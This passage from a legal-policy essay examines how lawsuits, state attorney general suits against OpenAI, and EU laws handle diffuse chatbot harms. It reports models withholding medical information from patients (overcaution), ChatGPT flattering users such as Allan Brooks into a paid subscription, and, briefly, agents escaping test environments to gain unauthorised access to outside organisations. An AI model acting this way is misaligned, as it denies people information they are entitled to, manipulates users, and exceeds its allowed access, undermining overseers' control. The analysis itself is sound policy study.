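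Gringras scored omissions from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more harmful ones. When Claude graded the answers, including its own, five models scored an average of 0.38 points worse with patients than with doctors. This average excludes the sixth model, GPT-5.2, because it returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' questions. When Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, the gap was 0.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36). But which models had the largest gaps depended on the grader. Claude's gap was 0.65 by its own grading and 0.06 by Gemini's, while Llama 4's was 0.38 by Claude's and 0.83 by Gemini's. With two other AI graders, the results were compatible with no overall gap.

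Claude also checked answers from eight of the pairs against lists of what a good answer should include. The table gives the average share of listed items that the answers covered, with half credit for partial coverage.

| What the answer should include | Patient asks | Doctor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice likely to conflict with safety training | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Other advice | 71.2% | 72.9% |

This is the best evidence that the models are withholding information, because a model that simply wrote worse answers for patients would probably do worse in both rows. But nobody double-checked this grading, and the paired questions differed in wording and some clinical details as well as in who was asking. Gringras also chose cases likely to make models overcautious, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

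### Why few people sue over an omission

The alprazolam patient at least knows that the chatbot refused. Someone who asks about headaches and gets a reassuring answer may never learn that the model would have mentioned a brain tumour if a doctor had asked. American law also imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, and the patient would have to prove that she would have acted differently if the chatbot had told her more.

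Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that such a suit could still succeed. A person who has no duty to help but starts helping anyway must take reasonable care. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a department store, and staff moved her to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store owed her no medical care, but moving her kept her away from anyone who might have called an ambulance. A chatbot that reassures a patient may similarly keep her from seeing a doctor.

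Causation may also be easier to prove than it looks. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis cut a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 per cent. His risk of death therefore rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and the probability of causation was

(75 − 61) / 75 = 19 per cent

which is too low under the usual rule. Washington's highest court nevertheless allowed a claim for the lost chance of survival, though some other states reject such claims. A chatbot user could support her claim by asking the same question as a doctor, provided the company still offered that model. But she would first have to suspect that something was missing.

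This gives companies a reason to prefer cautious answers, even when full answers would be better for patients. Suppose a full answer to 1,000 patients would prevent 20 seizures and cause two. The company could be sued over the two if it gave that answer, but would seldom be sued over the 20 if it didn't.

Gringras argues that companies have trained their models to be cautious for this reason, but *IatroBench* did not examine how the companies trained their models or why. He had predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to patients and to doctors. The correlation was only 0.10, though five models are too few to rule out a real link. Developers may instead be afraid of hurting someone, or human raters may prefer cautious answers. Models may also have learned from ordinary medical writing that doctors speak more freely to each other than to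 patients.

The evidence on doctors is more direct. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, which Gringras cites, 93 per cent reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. To show that fear of lawsuits also shapes AI companies' decisions, researchers would need the companies' own explanations or internal documents. An experiment that penalised omissions in training could show whether the reward causes them, but not why a company chose that reward.

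### What lawsuits bring to light

The public knows about Meta's research and its lawyers' advice largely because of lawsuits. The District of Columbia obtained the four documents in discovery, and the school districts' filing quotes others obtained the same way. Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that private lawyers have helped start car recalls by uncovering defects.

Such investigations are expensive, but the prospect of a large award makes them worth funding. Punitive damages give lawyers a further reason to look for proof that a company behaved badly. Several complaints against OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health. Whoever is right, a company that expects such an argument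 in court has a reason to test properly beforehand. OpenAI's evidence of care also helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit. A company can be liable in negligence for dangers it should have known about, so ignorance is not a complete defence.

Some scholars would rely mostly on courts. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. Lawmakers cannot predict how the technology will develop, the largest companies have the most influence over the rules, and those rules may be hard to change once the technology has moved on. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to withdraw from the state. He prefers general rules against fraud and injury, which judges can adapt case by case.

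The warning about hasty rules is sensible, but Dickinson does not compare how often legislatures and courts get things wrong. His argument is also weaker for harms like Ruth's, because judges cannot adapt the law to a danger that nobody sues over. Lawmakers could require companies to measure a harm without knowing how large it was or how to fix it. They could still choose a poor measure or impose costs that only large companies could afford.

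### Which effect is stronger

Nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to run, so we have no good estimate of how much research the threat of lawsuits prevents. For deaths and other severe injuries, I expect legal discovery to reveal more than that threat suppresses, because victims' families have a reason to sue and their lawyers have a reason to search company records thoroughly.

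The balance is worse for diffuse harm. Suppose a company considers measuring whether its chatbot makes people like Ruth slower to apologise. Ruth is unlikely to sue, but the study could still help the Raines' lawyers by showing that the company knew its chatbot was sycophantic. Lawsuits over severe harms can therefore discourage research into mild ones. Discovery in those suits might reveal such a study, but only if the company had run it. This can also take a long time. The Project Mercury results came out in court filings five years after the study.

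Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of doing research by barring plaintiffs from using it in court. Similarly, American courts usually do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence. But excluding the research would also deprive injured people of some of their best evidence. A legal duty to do the research would avoid this trade-off, because a company could no longer protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

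## State lawsuits that need no injured plaintiff

A state attorney general could sue a chatbot's developer even if no user has complained. Every American state has a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state can usually enforce it without proving that any particular person was injured. Between June and November 2026, at least 11 states sued OpenAI, mostly under laws of this kind. Most of these suits mention sycophancy and lost critical thinking, which makes them the strongest counterexample to the idea that lawsuits miss such harms.

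### What Florida alleges

Florida sued first, on June 1, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman as defendants and makes ten claims. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Five resemble claims an injured person might bring, such as negligence and product liability, and the last is public nuisance.

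Most of the complaint concerns suicides, shootings and children's data, but paragraph 104 is about sycophancy. Florida alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, and that the company made it reluctant to say no to draw them into longer conversations. These conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead some users to buy more expensive subscriptions. The main example is Allan Brooks, who never finished high school. ChatGPT convinced him that he had broken modern cryptography and told him he would need the paid version to develop his theory. He bought it at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges.

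In paragraphs 116 to 125, on critical thinking, Florida cites several studies and a Brookings report on schools, and concludes that reliance on ChatGPT "is destroying users' ability to learn". The state is now suing over much the same loss as Nina's in algebra, which she would have trouble suing over herself.

Ruth's problem comes up only briefly. In paragraph 84 the psychologist Anne Maheux warns that chatbots designed to agree may lead young people to expect that friends, partners and parents will never disagree with them. Florida cites no study that tested this prediction.

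### What the state has to prove

Under the Florida statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to find anyone who believed the misleading statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida also invokes an older, looser test, which covers practices that offend public policy and are immoral or unscrupulous.

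| | A user's negligence suit | The state's deception claim | The state's unfairness claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must come forward | The injured person | Nobody | Nobody |
| Harm | An injury that courts compensate | A likelihood of misleading consumers to their detriment | Substantial injury to consumers |
| Causation | The user's own injury, more likely than not | No individual injury | Injury to consumers as a group |
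| Benefits of the practice | Part of judging reasonable care | Mostly irrelevant | Must not outweigh the injury |

The change to causation matters most. In the earlier example, chatbot use added five cases of depression per 10,000 people, but no individual could win on the rates alone. The state could rely on the added cases without identifying the people affected. With 5 million users in the state, there would be 2,500 added cases.

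Small losses can count too. Under Florida's statute, judges must give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interprets a similar federal law. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". A federal appeals court applied this idea in *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), after a pest control company raised annual fees it had promised to keep fixed. About 207,000 customers paid more than $7 million extra, or roughly $35 each. The imaginary shopping assistant that costs each user $2 would fit this precedent well.

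Florida can also seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This weakens the defence that the company never measured the harm. Fixing the shopping assistant would cost $20 million, so the company would expect to save money by fixing it if it thought a $100 million penalty was more than 20% likely, even if no user ever sued.

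Unnoticed harm puts a private plaintiff at a disadvantage, but it helps a state bringing an unfairness claim, because people can hardly avoid an influence they don't know about. Ruth's difficulty is that, under the same FTC policy statement, emotional and other subjective harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Her month of needless anger at her sister is probably that kind of harm. Nina's exam result is more objective, though courts have little experience of treating a skill someone didn't learn as a consumer injury.

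The benefits are also harder to dismiss than the Florida Attorney General suggests. Florida argues that the dangers outweigh "any benefits of ChatGPT use", so OpenAI can respond by listing everything useful that ChatGPT does. The legal test concerns the benefits of the practice in question, so Florida would have an easier case if it asked what users gain from flattery, compared with a version of the same chatbot that flatters them less.

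### How well the cited studies support the claims

Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is sycophantic is a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because "yes" is often the right answer, such as when someone asks whether ChatGPT can check a letter. Florida doesn't cite the experiments by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which included a human comparison and would have been better evidence.

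The Florida Attorney General describes the survey of 319 office workers less accurately, saying it found that excessive AI use "leads to weakened judgment and critical thinking skills". The workers reported how much critical thinking they did on particular tasks, and nobody tested their skills. The study's title, which Florida prints in a footnote, refers to "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort". Florida also quotes the study on "diminished skill for independent problem-solving", but the researchers wrote only that AI could lead to this.

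Florida also cites the brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues for the claim that 83 per cent of AI users could not remember a passage they had just written. That was 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group, and ChatGPT had helped to write the passages. Florida adds that brain activity was "almost halved", but the study's main measure was connectivity between brain regions.

Florida cites the European broadcasters' study as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, saying that about 45 per cent of chatbots' answers about world events contain errors. That figure includes poor sourcing, and only 20 per cent of answers had major inaccuracies. It is also an average across four chatbots, and Google's Gemini did far worse than the rest. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35 per cent.

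These exaggerations may do little harm at first, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true. At trial, however, OpenAI's experts could easily rebut them. Florida could make a better case on learning by citing the Turkish school experiment, which it also leaves out. That experiment showed an injury (lower test scores) and a feasible alternative (a tutor that gives hints).

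### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or river. A private person can usually sue only if they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, but the state can sue on the public's behalf. A court can then order the defendant to stop the interference and pay to fix the problem.

This kind of lawsuit is formally the closest fit for damage to shared knowledge, because that damage has no obvious private plaintiff. In the *TransUnion* example, Maine could sue over a factory in Maine even though a resident of Hawaii could not. The Florida Attorney General lists cognitive decline and AI addiction among the harms that make ChatGPT a nuisance, but the claim relies on public rights to health, safety and peace. A court would have to go further to recognise a public right to well-stocked programming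 forums or to elections in which AI has not nudged voters.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that it does not cover making and selling a lawful product. But in 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier. Their liability rested on what they had known and advertised, so a company that did not know of a harm might have a better defence.

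### Eleven states and a subpoena

OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because one claim relies on federal rules about children's data (WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026)). In September the judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)), so the federal rules on standing do not apply to it.

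Later that month Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Florida also wants ChatGPT to stop prolonging conversations and using first-person language. The motion appears to still be pending.

Such an order could dictate the company's precautions, which an award of damages could not. But none of these requests would require ChatGPT to disagree with users. To order a chatbot to be less sycophantic, a court would need a measurable standard, such as how often the chatbot sides with the user in disputes where independent readers think the user was wrong.

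In June a group of states also opened a joint investigation of OpenAI, and their subpoena covers sycophancy. The investigation could matter more for mild harms than any of the complaints, because state investigators, unlike Ruth, can demand records before they sue. If OpenAI has tested how flattery affects how long people stay or what they do next, the states may learn of those tests without first proving a case.

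On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They mention harm to critical thinking and treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged, but most of their examples involve physical harm or something that could lead to it.

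The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users in response.

Texas followed on October 23 with a consumer protection suit over harmful advice and children's addiction (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued in November, alleging a public nuisance and deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). All these cases are at an early stage, and no jury has heard one.

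### What states won from Meta

A case against Meta suggests how much such suits can win. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the award implies at least 75,000 violations. The young woman who sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles won $6 million that month. Her lawyers had to prove that the platforms had harmed her in particular, whereas New Mexico's penalty depended on the number of violations.

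In August Meta agreed to a children's safety settlement worth $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That is 3,000 times the Los Angeles award. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the states' winnings from Meta at $942 million, which presumably excludes the settlement. Either sum is large enough to influence a company's design decisions.

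But the states had unusually good evidence against Meta, including the company's own research and testimony from former employees. The settlement also came almost three years after they filed the main multistate suit. If a case against OpenAI took that long, the resulting order could concern a model the company has already retired, as could a verdict in the private suits.

### Private ways to pool small claims

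Private plaintiffs can make small claims worth bringing by joining in a class action, but many contracts rule that out. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court let AT&T enforce a contract clause that required each customer to arbitrate alone. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, quoted another judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A state that has not signed such a clause can usually sue despite it.

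Even without an arbitration clause, a class action needs questions that a court can answer for all members at once, and covert persuasion raises few of them. The company would ask whether each member had discussed the policy with the chatbot, what she had thought beforehand and why she changed her mind. If the effect was the 1 percentage point found in the eight-week experiment, perhaps one member in 100 switched sides because of the chatbot, and no one could identify which members did.

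A class would do better to claim that its members overpaid. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for an assistant advertised as politically neutral, and a hidden slant makes it worth 5 per cent less. Each person has lost $1 a month, and the class has lost $10 million a month, whether or not the slant changed anyone's mind. This claim fails if the assistant is free or the company never promised neutrality. In October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action, which Bernard and Hendrix also describe, over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. That claim is more promising for a class, since the company may have treated many children's data in the same way.

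Statutory damages remove the need to value a loss, because the legislature sets the sum in advance. Illinois law gives people at least $1,000 if a company collects their face scans or other biometric data without consent, and in 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that they can sue without showing any further injury. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a class action under this law, although many users had probably never noticed the scanning. No comparable statute sets damages for covert persuasion. A legislature writing one would have to define when a slanted answer becomes a violation, and the First Amendment would probably prevent it from doing so for political topics. In federal court, plaintiffs would still need the concrete injury that most of the class in *TransUnion* lacked.

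California's Supreme Court adopted market-share liability for the drug DES in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), and Lior proposes it for AI. It would let a plaintiff recover damages without identifying which company harmed her, but it assumes that the companies' products are interchangeable. That may be roughly true of the writing assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested, since all three made people sound more extreme. It is not true of deliberate persuasion if one company's chatbot favours a tax cut and another's opposes it. In both cases, someone must still prove an injury before the companies can be made to share liability for it.

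Punitive damages could make a company pay for harm to victims who never sue. If only one victim in 100 wins, the company must pay 100 times that person's loss to cover the full harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. At that ratio, a company pays ten times each winner's loss, including compensation, which covers the full harm only if at least one victim in ten wins.

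Courts sometimes allow higher punitive damages when the loss is small and the conduct outrageous. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a motel knowingly rented out rooms infested with bedbugs. Two guests each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a wrongdoer who gets caught only half the time should pay twice as much. But the guests had bites to show the jury, while someone whose opinion shifted slightly has no compensatory award for punitive damages to multiply.

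The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a more ambitious use of punitive damages, aimed at catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them. When an AI system causes a smaller injury that reveals a risk of catastrophe, the developer would also pay for that risk. Suppose a flaw had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and was also likely to cause smaller injuries to 100 people. The expected loss from the catastrophe would be $10 million, so courts could add $100,000 in punitive damages to each of the 100 cases.

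This idea could be adapted to sycophancy by making the company pay something for people like Ruth whenever someone like Martin wins. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's proposal may be easier to defend because it concerns risks that have not yet come about. Covert persuasion presents a more basic obstacle because it seldom produces someone like Martin, since a chatbot might slightly sway a million voters without putting any of them in hospital.

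### What state suits still depend on

State suits avoid many of these obstacles, but their deception claims depend on what companies say about themselves. Florida relies on advertisements that promote ChatGPT for managing people's health and on OpenAI's assurances about teenagers. A company that advertised its chatbot as a cheerful companion and never mentioned accuracy would have made fewer promises that a state could challenge as deceptive. A company that loses may also change its advertising and leave the model alone. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, quoted by Stan, told OpenAI to "stop calling it safe", and dropping that claim would cost the company less than changing the model.

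Florida could argue that OpenAI deceived people by not disclosing sycophancy, since the statute covers omissions. But OpenAI published an account of the April 2025 update within days, and it tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Similar disclaimers helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit. An unfairness claim does not depend on advertising, but it requires proof of substantial injury, and the evidence on everyday flattery is weakest on that point.

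Dramatic injuries also remain important in these lawsuits, even though the law doesn't require an injured plaintiff. Only ten of the 141 factual paragraphs in the Florida Attorney General's complaint concern critical thinking, while 31 concern Altman's career and character. The complaint describes Adam Raine's death and the shooting at Florida State University in far more vivid detail than anyone's weakened reasoning. Most attorneys general are elected, and they have to choose which companies to sue on a limited budget. Several of the claims also require the state to show that OpenAI's conduct caused damage, and the fraud claim requires it to show that consumers relied on the company's promises. Those claims are much easier to prove when a teenager has died than when test scores have fallen slightly.

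Political choices matter most when the harm is political. According to Newsroom America, seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, whereas 42 attorneys general from both parties sued Meta in 2023. California's suit makes the campaign against OpenAI less partisan. But an attorney general deciding whether a chatbot is covertly persuading voters would be judging speech about their own party. In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He presented the rankings as a possible consumer protection violation. A Democratic attorney general could make similar demands over a chatbot that praised Trump, and neither would have much reason to investigate a slant that helped their own party.

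Courts can block such investigations. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Texas consumer protection investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Such orders protect critics and companies from abuse, but they don't give anyone a reason to look for bias that an attorney general prefers to ignore.

OpenAI's main defences in the private suits would only partly work against the states. In cases over the Florida State shooting, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Florida's consumer protection statute covers services as well as goods, so claims under it survive even if ChatGPT is a service. The argument about criminals does not apply to claims about flattery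 or lost skills.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. A widow suing OpenAI over the same shooting argues that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and a state may have to make a similar argument. Misleading advertising gets no constitutional protection, so the claims about OpenAI's marketing are fairly secure. An order governing how ChatGPT answers questions is much more vulnerable, especially if the questions are about politics. The states' safest claims therefore don't address ChatGPT's answers, which cause most of the diffuse harm.

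An attorney general also has to suspect something before investigating. The states ask about sycophancy because OpenAI admitted to it, users mocked it and grieving families sued over it. A well-hidden political slant might lead to none of these. The states' subpoena can also obtain results only from tests that OpenAI chose to run.

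## Laws that require companies to look for harm

Legislatures can order tests that a company would rather not run. This is ex ante oversight, which means duties to test, monitor or disclose that apply before anyone has proved harm. The European Union (EU) has several such laws in force, California and New York have passed narrower ones, and members of Congress have proposed others. Whether they help someone like Ruth depends on when the duty applies, who looks for the harm, who sees the results, and whether a slight harm to many people counts.

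An imaginary update can show how each law would apply. In February 2027, when nearly all of these laws will apply, a company releases a new version of a chatbot that has 100 million users in Europe and the United States. In quarrels where independent readers blame the user, the new version takes the user's side 55 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the old one. If each user asks about one such quarrel a month, the chatbot wrongly backs five million more people every month. Nobody has complained, and the company has not measured the change.

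### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can act without an injured person coming forward, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

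Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a model can break the ban without any human intending it, for example by learning manipulative techniques because they earned good ratings. This holds even though the article refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which seems to exclude an accident of training. Training produces sycophancy in much the same way, and one of the papers the guidelines cite on this point has "sycophancy" in its title.

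The imaginary update would probably still be legal, because its effects are too small. The ban requires a substantial loss of the ability to make an informed decision, and the harm must also be significant. The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the European Commission adds that the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". On the natural reading, a large number of victims cannot make a trivial harm significant, so the ban would not cover the shopping assistant that costs 100 million people $2 each.

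Martin has a better case. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. It would break the ban if its provider had not taken suitable precautions, even if the provider intended no harm. The Commission also accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and go unnoticed at first. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that this will help much in practice, because a chatbot can worsen someone's mental health through months of conversations that each seem insignificant. He also doubts the value of the Act's requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI, since some evidence suggests that such labels deepen users' trust.

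Covert political persuasion also fits the ban poorly. The guidelines mainly concern physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a changed vote is none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes the similar point that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. Under a separate exclusion, if a company has warned users that its chatbot makes mistakes and has built in safeguards, an invented answer may not count as deceptive, at least outside sensitive fields such as health, education and elections. That exclusion could apply to a false answer about Ruth's kitchen floor.

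The Commission wants the bans read narrowly, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the highest fines.

### Duties on the most capable models

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more likely to cover slight harms. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the Act's *Recital 110*, these risks grow with a model's reach, so a slight harm is more likely to qualify if it is spread across many users.

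Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to identify, analyse and reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act bind every developer of such a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

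The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, particularly where people cannot reasonably detect it. This describes a chatbot that quietly argues for a tax cut well, but it fits the imaginary update poorly, because the update has no strategy and would side with either Ruth or her sister, depending on who was using it.

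Signatories must also list other risks that could be systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the types to consider include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being, so sycophancy could go on the list. The company then decides whether the risk is systemic. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but it doesn't settle whether severity means the harm to each person or the total. Five million mistaken verdicts a month might be severe in total, but a company that looked at one user at a time would see only small harms, such as Ruth being slightly slower to apologise.

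Samwald and colleagues give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, some grounds to object if the company dismisses the risk. They endorse precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, and they expect signatories to use at least the state of the art in most cases. Since OpenAI publicly regretted having no sycophancy test in April 2025, a developer would struggle to argue that the state of the art excludes such a test.

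A company must fully assess a model before release, with lighter tests at intervals and monitoring afterwards. It also has reason to review its safety procedures if the model's "propensities" change materially. An update that makes a model more agreeable changes a propensity, but the company will find out only if its routine tests happen to measure agreement. Even a thorough assessment would mostly stay private, because the company sends its report to the AI Office in confidence and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories publish summaries only "as necessary".

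But the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's tests. It can demand access to the model and, unlike Ruth, can see the company's documents without a lawsuit. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

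### What the AI Office has asked for so far

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The publicly known cases involve hacking. That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these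 incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. That exemption would not help the company with the sycophantic update, because its users already have the update. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial on ordinary users would probably fall under the Act.

The AI Office is unlikely to look for slight changes in flattery soon. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whose duties include alerting it to systemic risks. But the panel's special meeting in October was about loss of control, including AI systems that improve themselves (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the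 Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU would probably be no quicker to notice a chatbot becoming five percentage points more agreeable.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, lets more people look for harm. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the European Commission designated as a very large search engine, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of turnover.

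The DSA's threshold for harm depends on the subject. OpenAI must consider "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public debate and elections, so even a slight political slant belongs in the assessment. For a person's physical and mental well-being, the DSA refers to "serious negative consequences", which probably leaves out Ruth's needless month of anger.

It is also unclear whether Ruth's conversation counts as using a search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. But most people know ChatGPT mainly as a chatbot, and it can answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system". If the Commission disagrees, a question about school funding might be covered because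 ChatGPT searched the web to answer it, while advice about a sister given without a search would not be.

The Commission has already used the DSA to stop a product feature without having to prove that it had harmed anyone. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission suspected that the rewards were addictive and opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days. It made a binding promise not to bring them back 105 days after the case began, while the states' case against Meta took almost three years to settle.

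But the duty to assess a change in advance covers only new functions likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. Unlike a rewards scheme, a slightly more agreeable model is not an obvious candidate. If the imaginary update were to ChatGPT, OpenAI might not have to mention it until its second yearly assessment, in January 2028, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

Outside researchers might find it sooner. The DSA lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI answers draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI how often each version of ChatGPT took the user's side, even if ChatGPT had not harmed them. They would have to connect the question to a systemic risk, and OpenAI might object that the data would reveal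 users' secrets or its own. The separate right to collect publicly visible data is less useful here because people's chats are private. The Commission does enforce researcher access. Violations of those rules were one of the grounds for its €120 million fine against the social network X in December 2025.

### European liability law

The EU also tried to make lawsuits over AI easier. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had led to what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped Ruth little, because she would still have had to prove that the AI's output caused the damage, which she cannot do.

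The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, while most American courts have not settled whether software is one. A claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Once she has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective.

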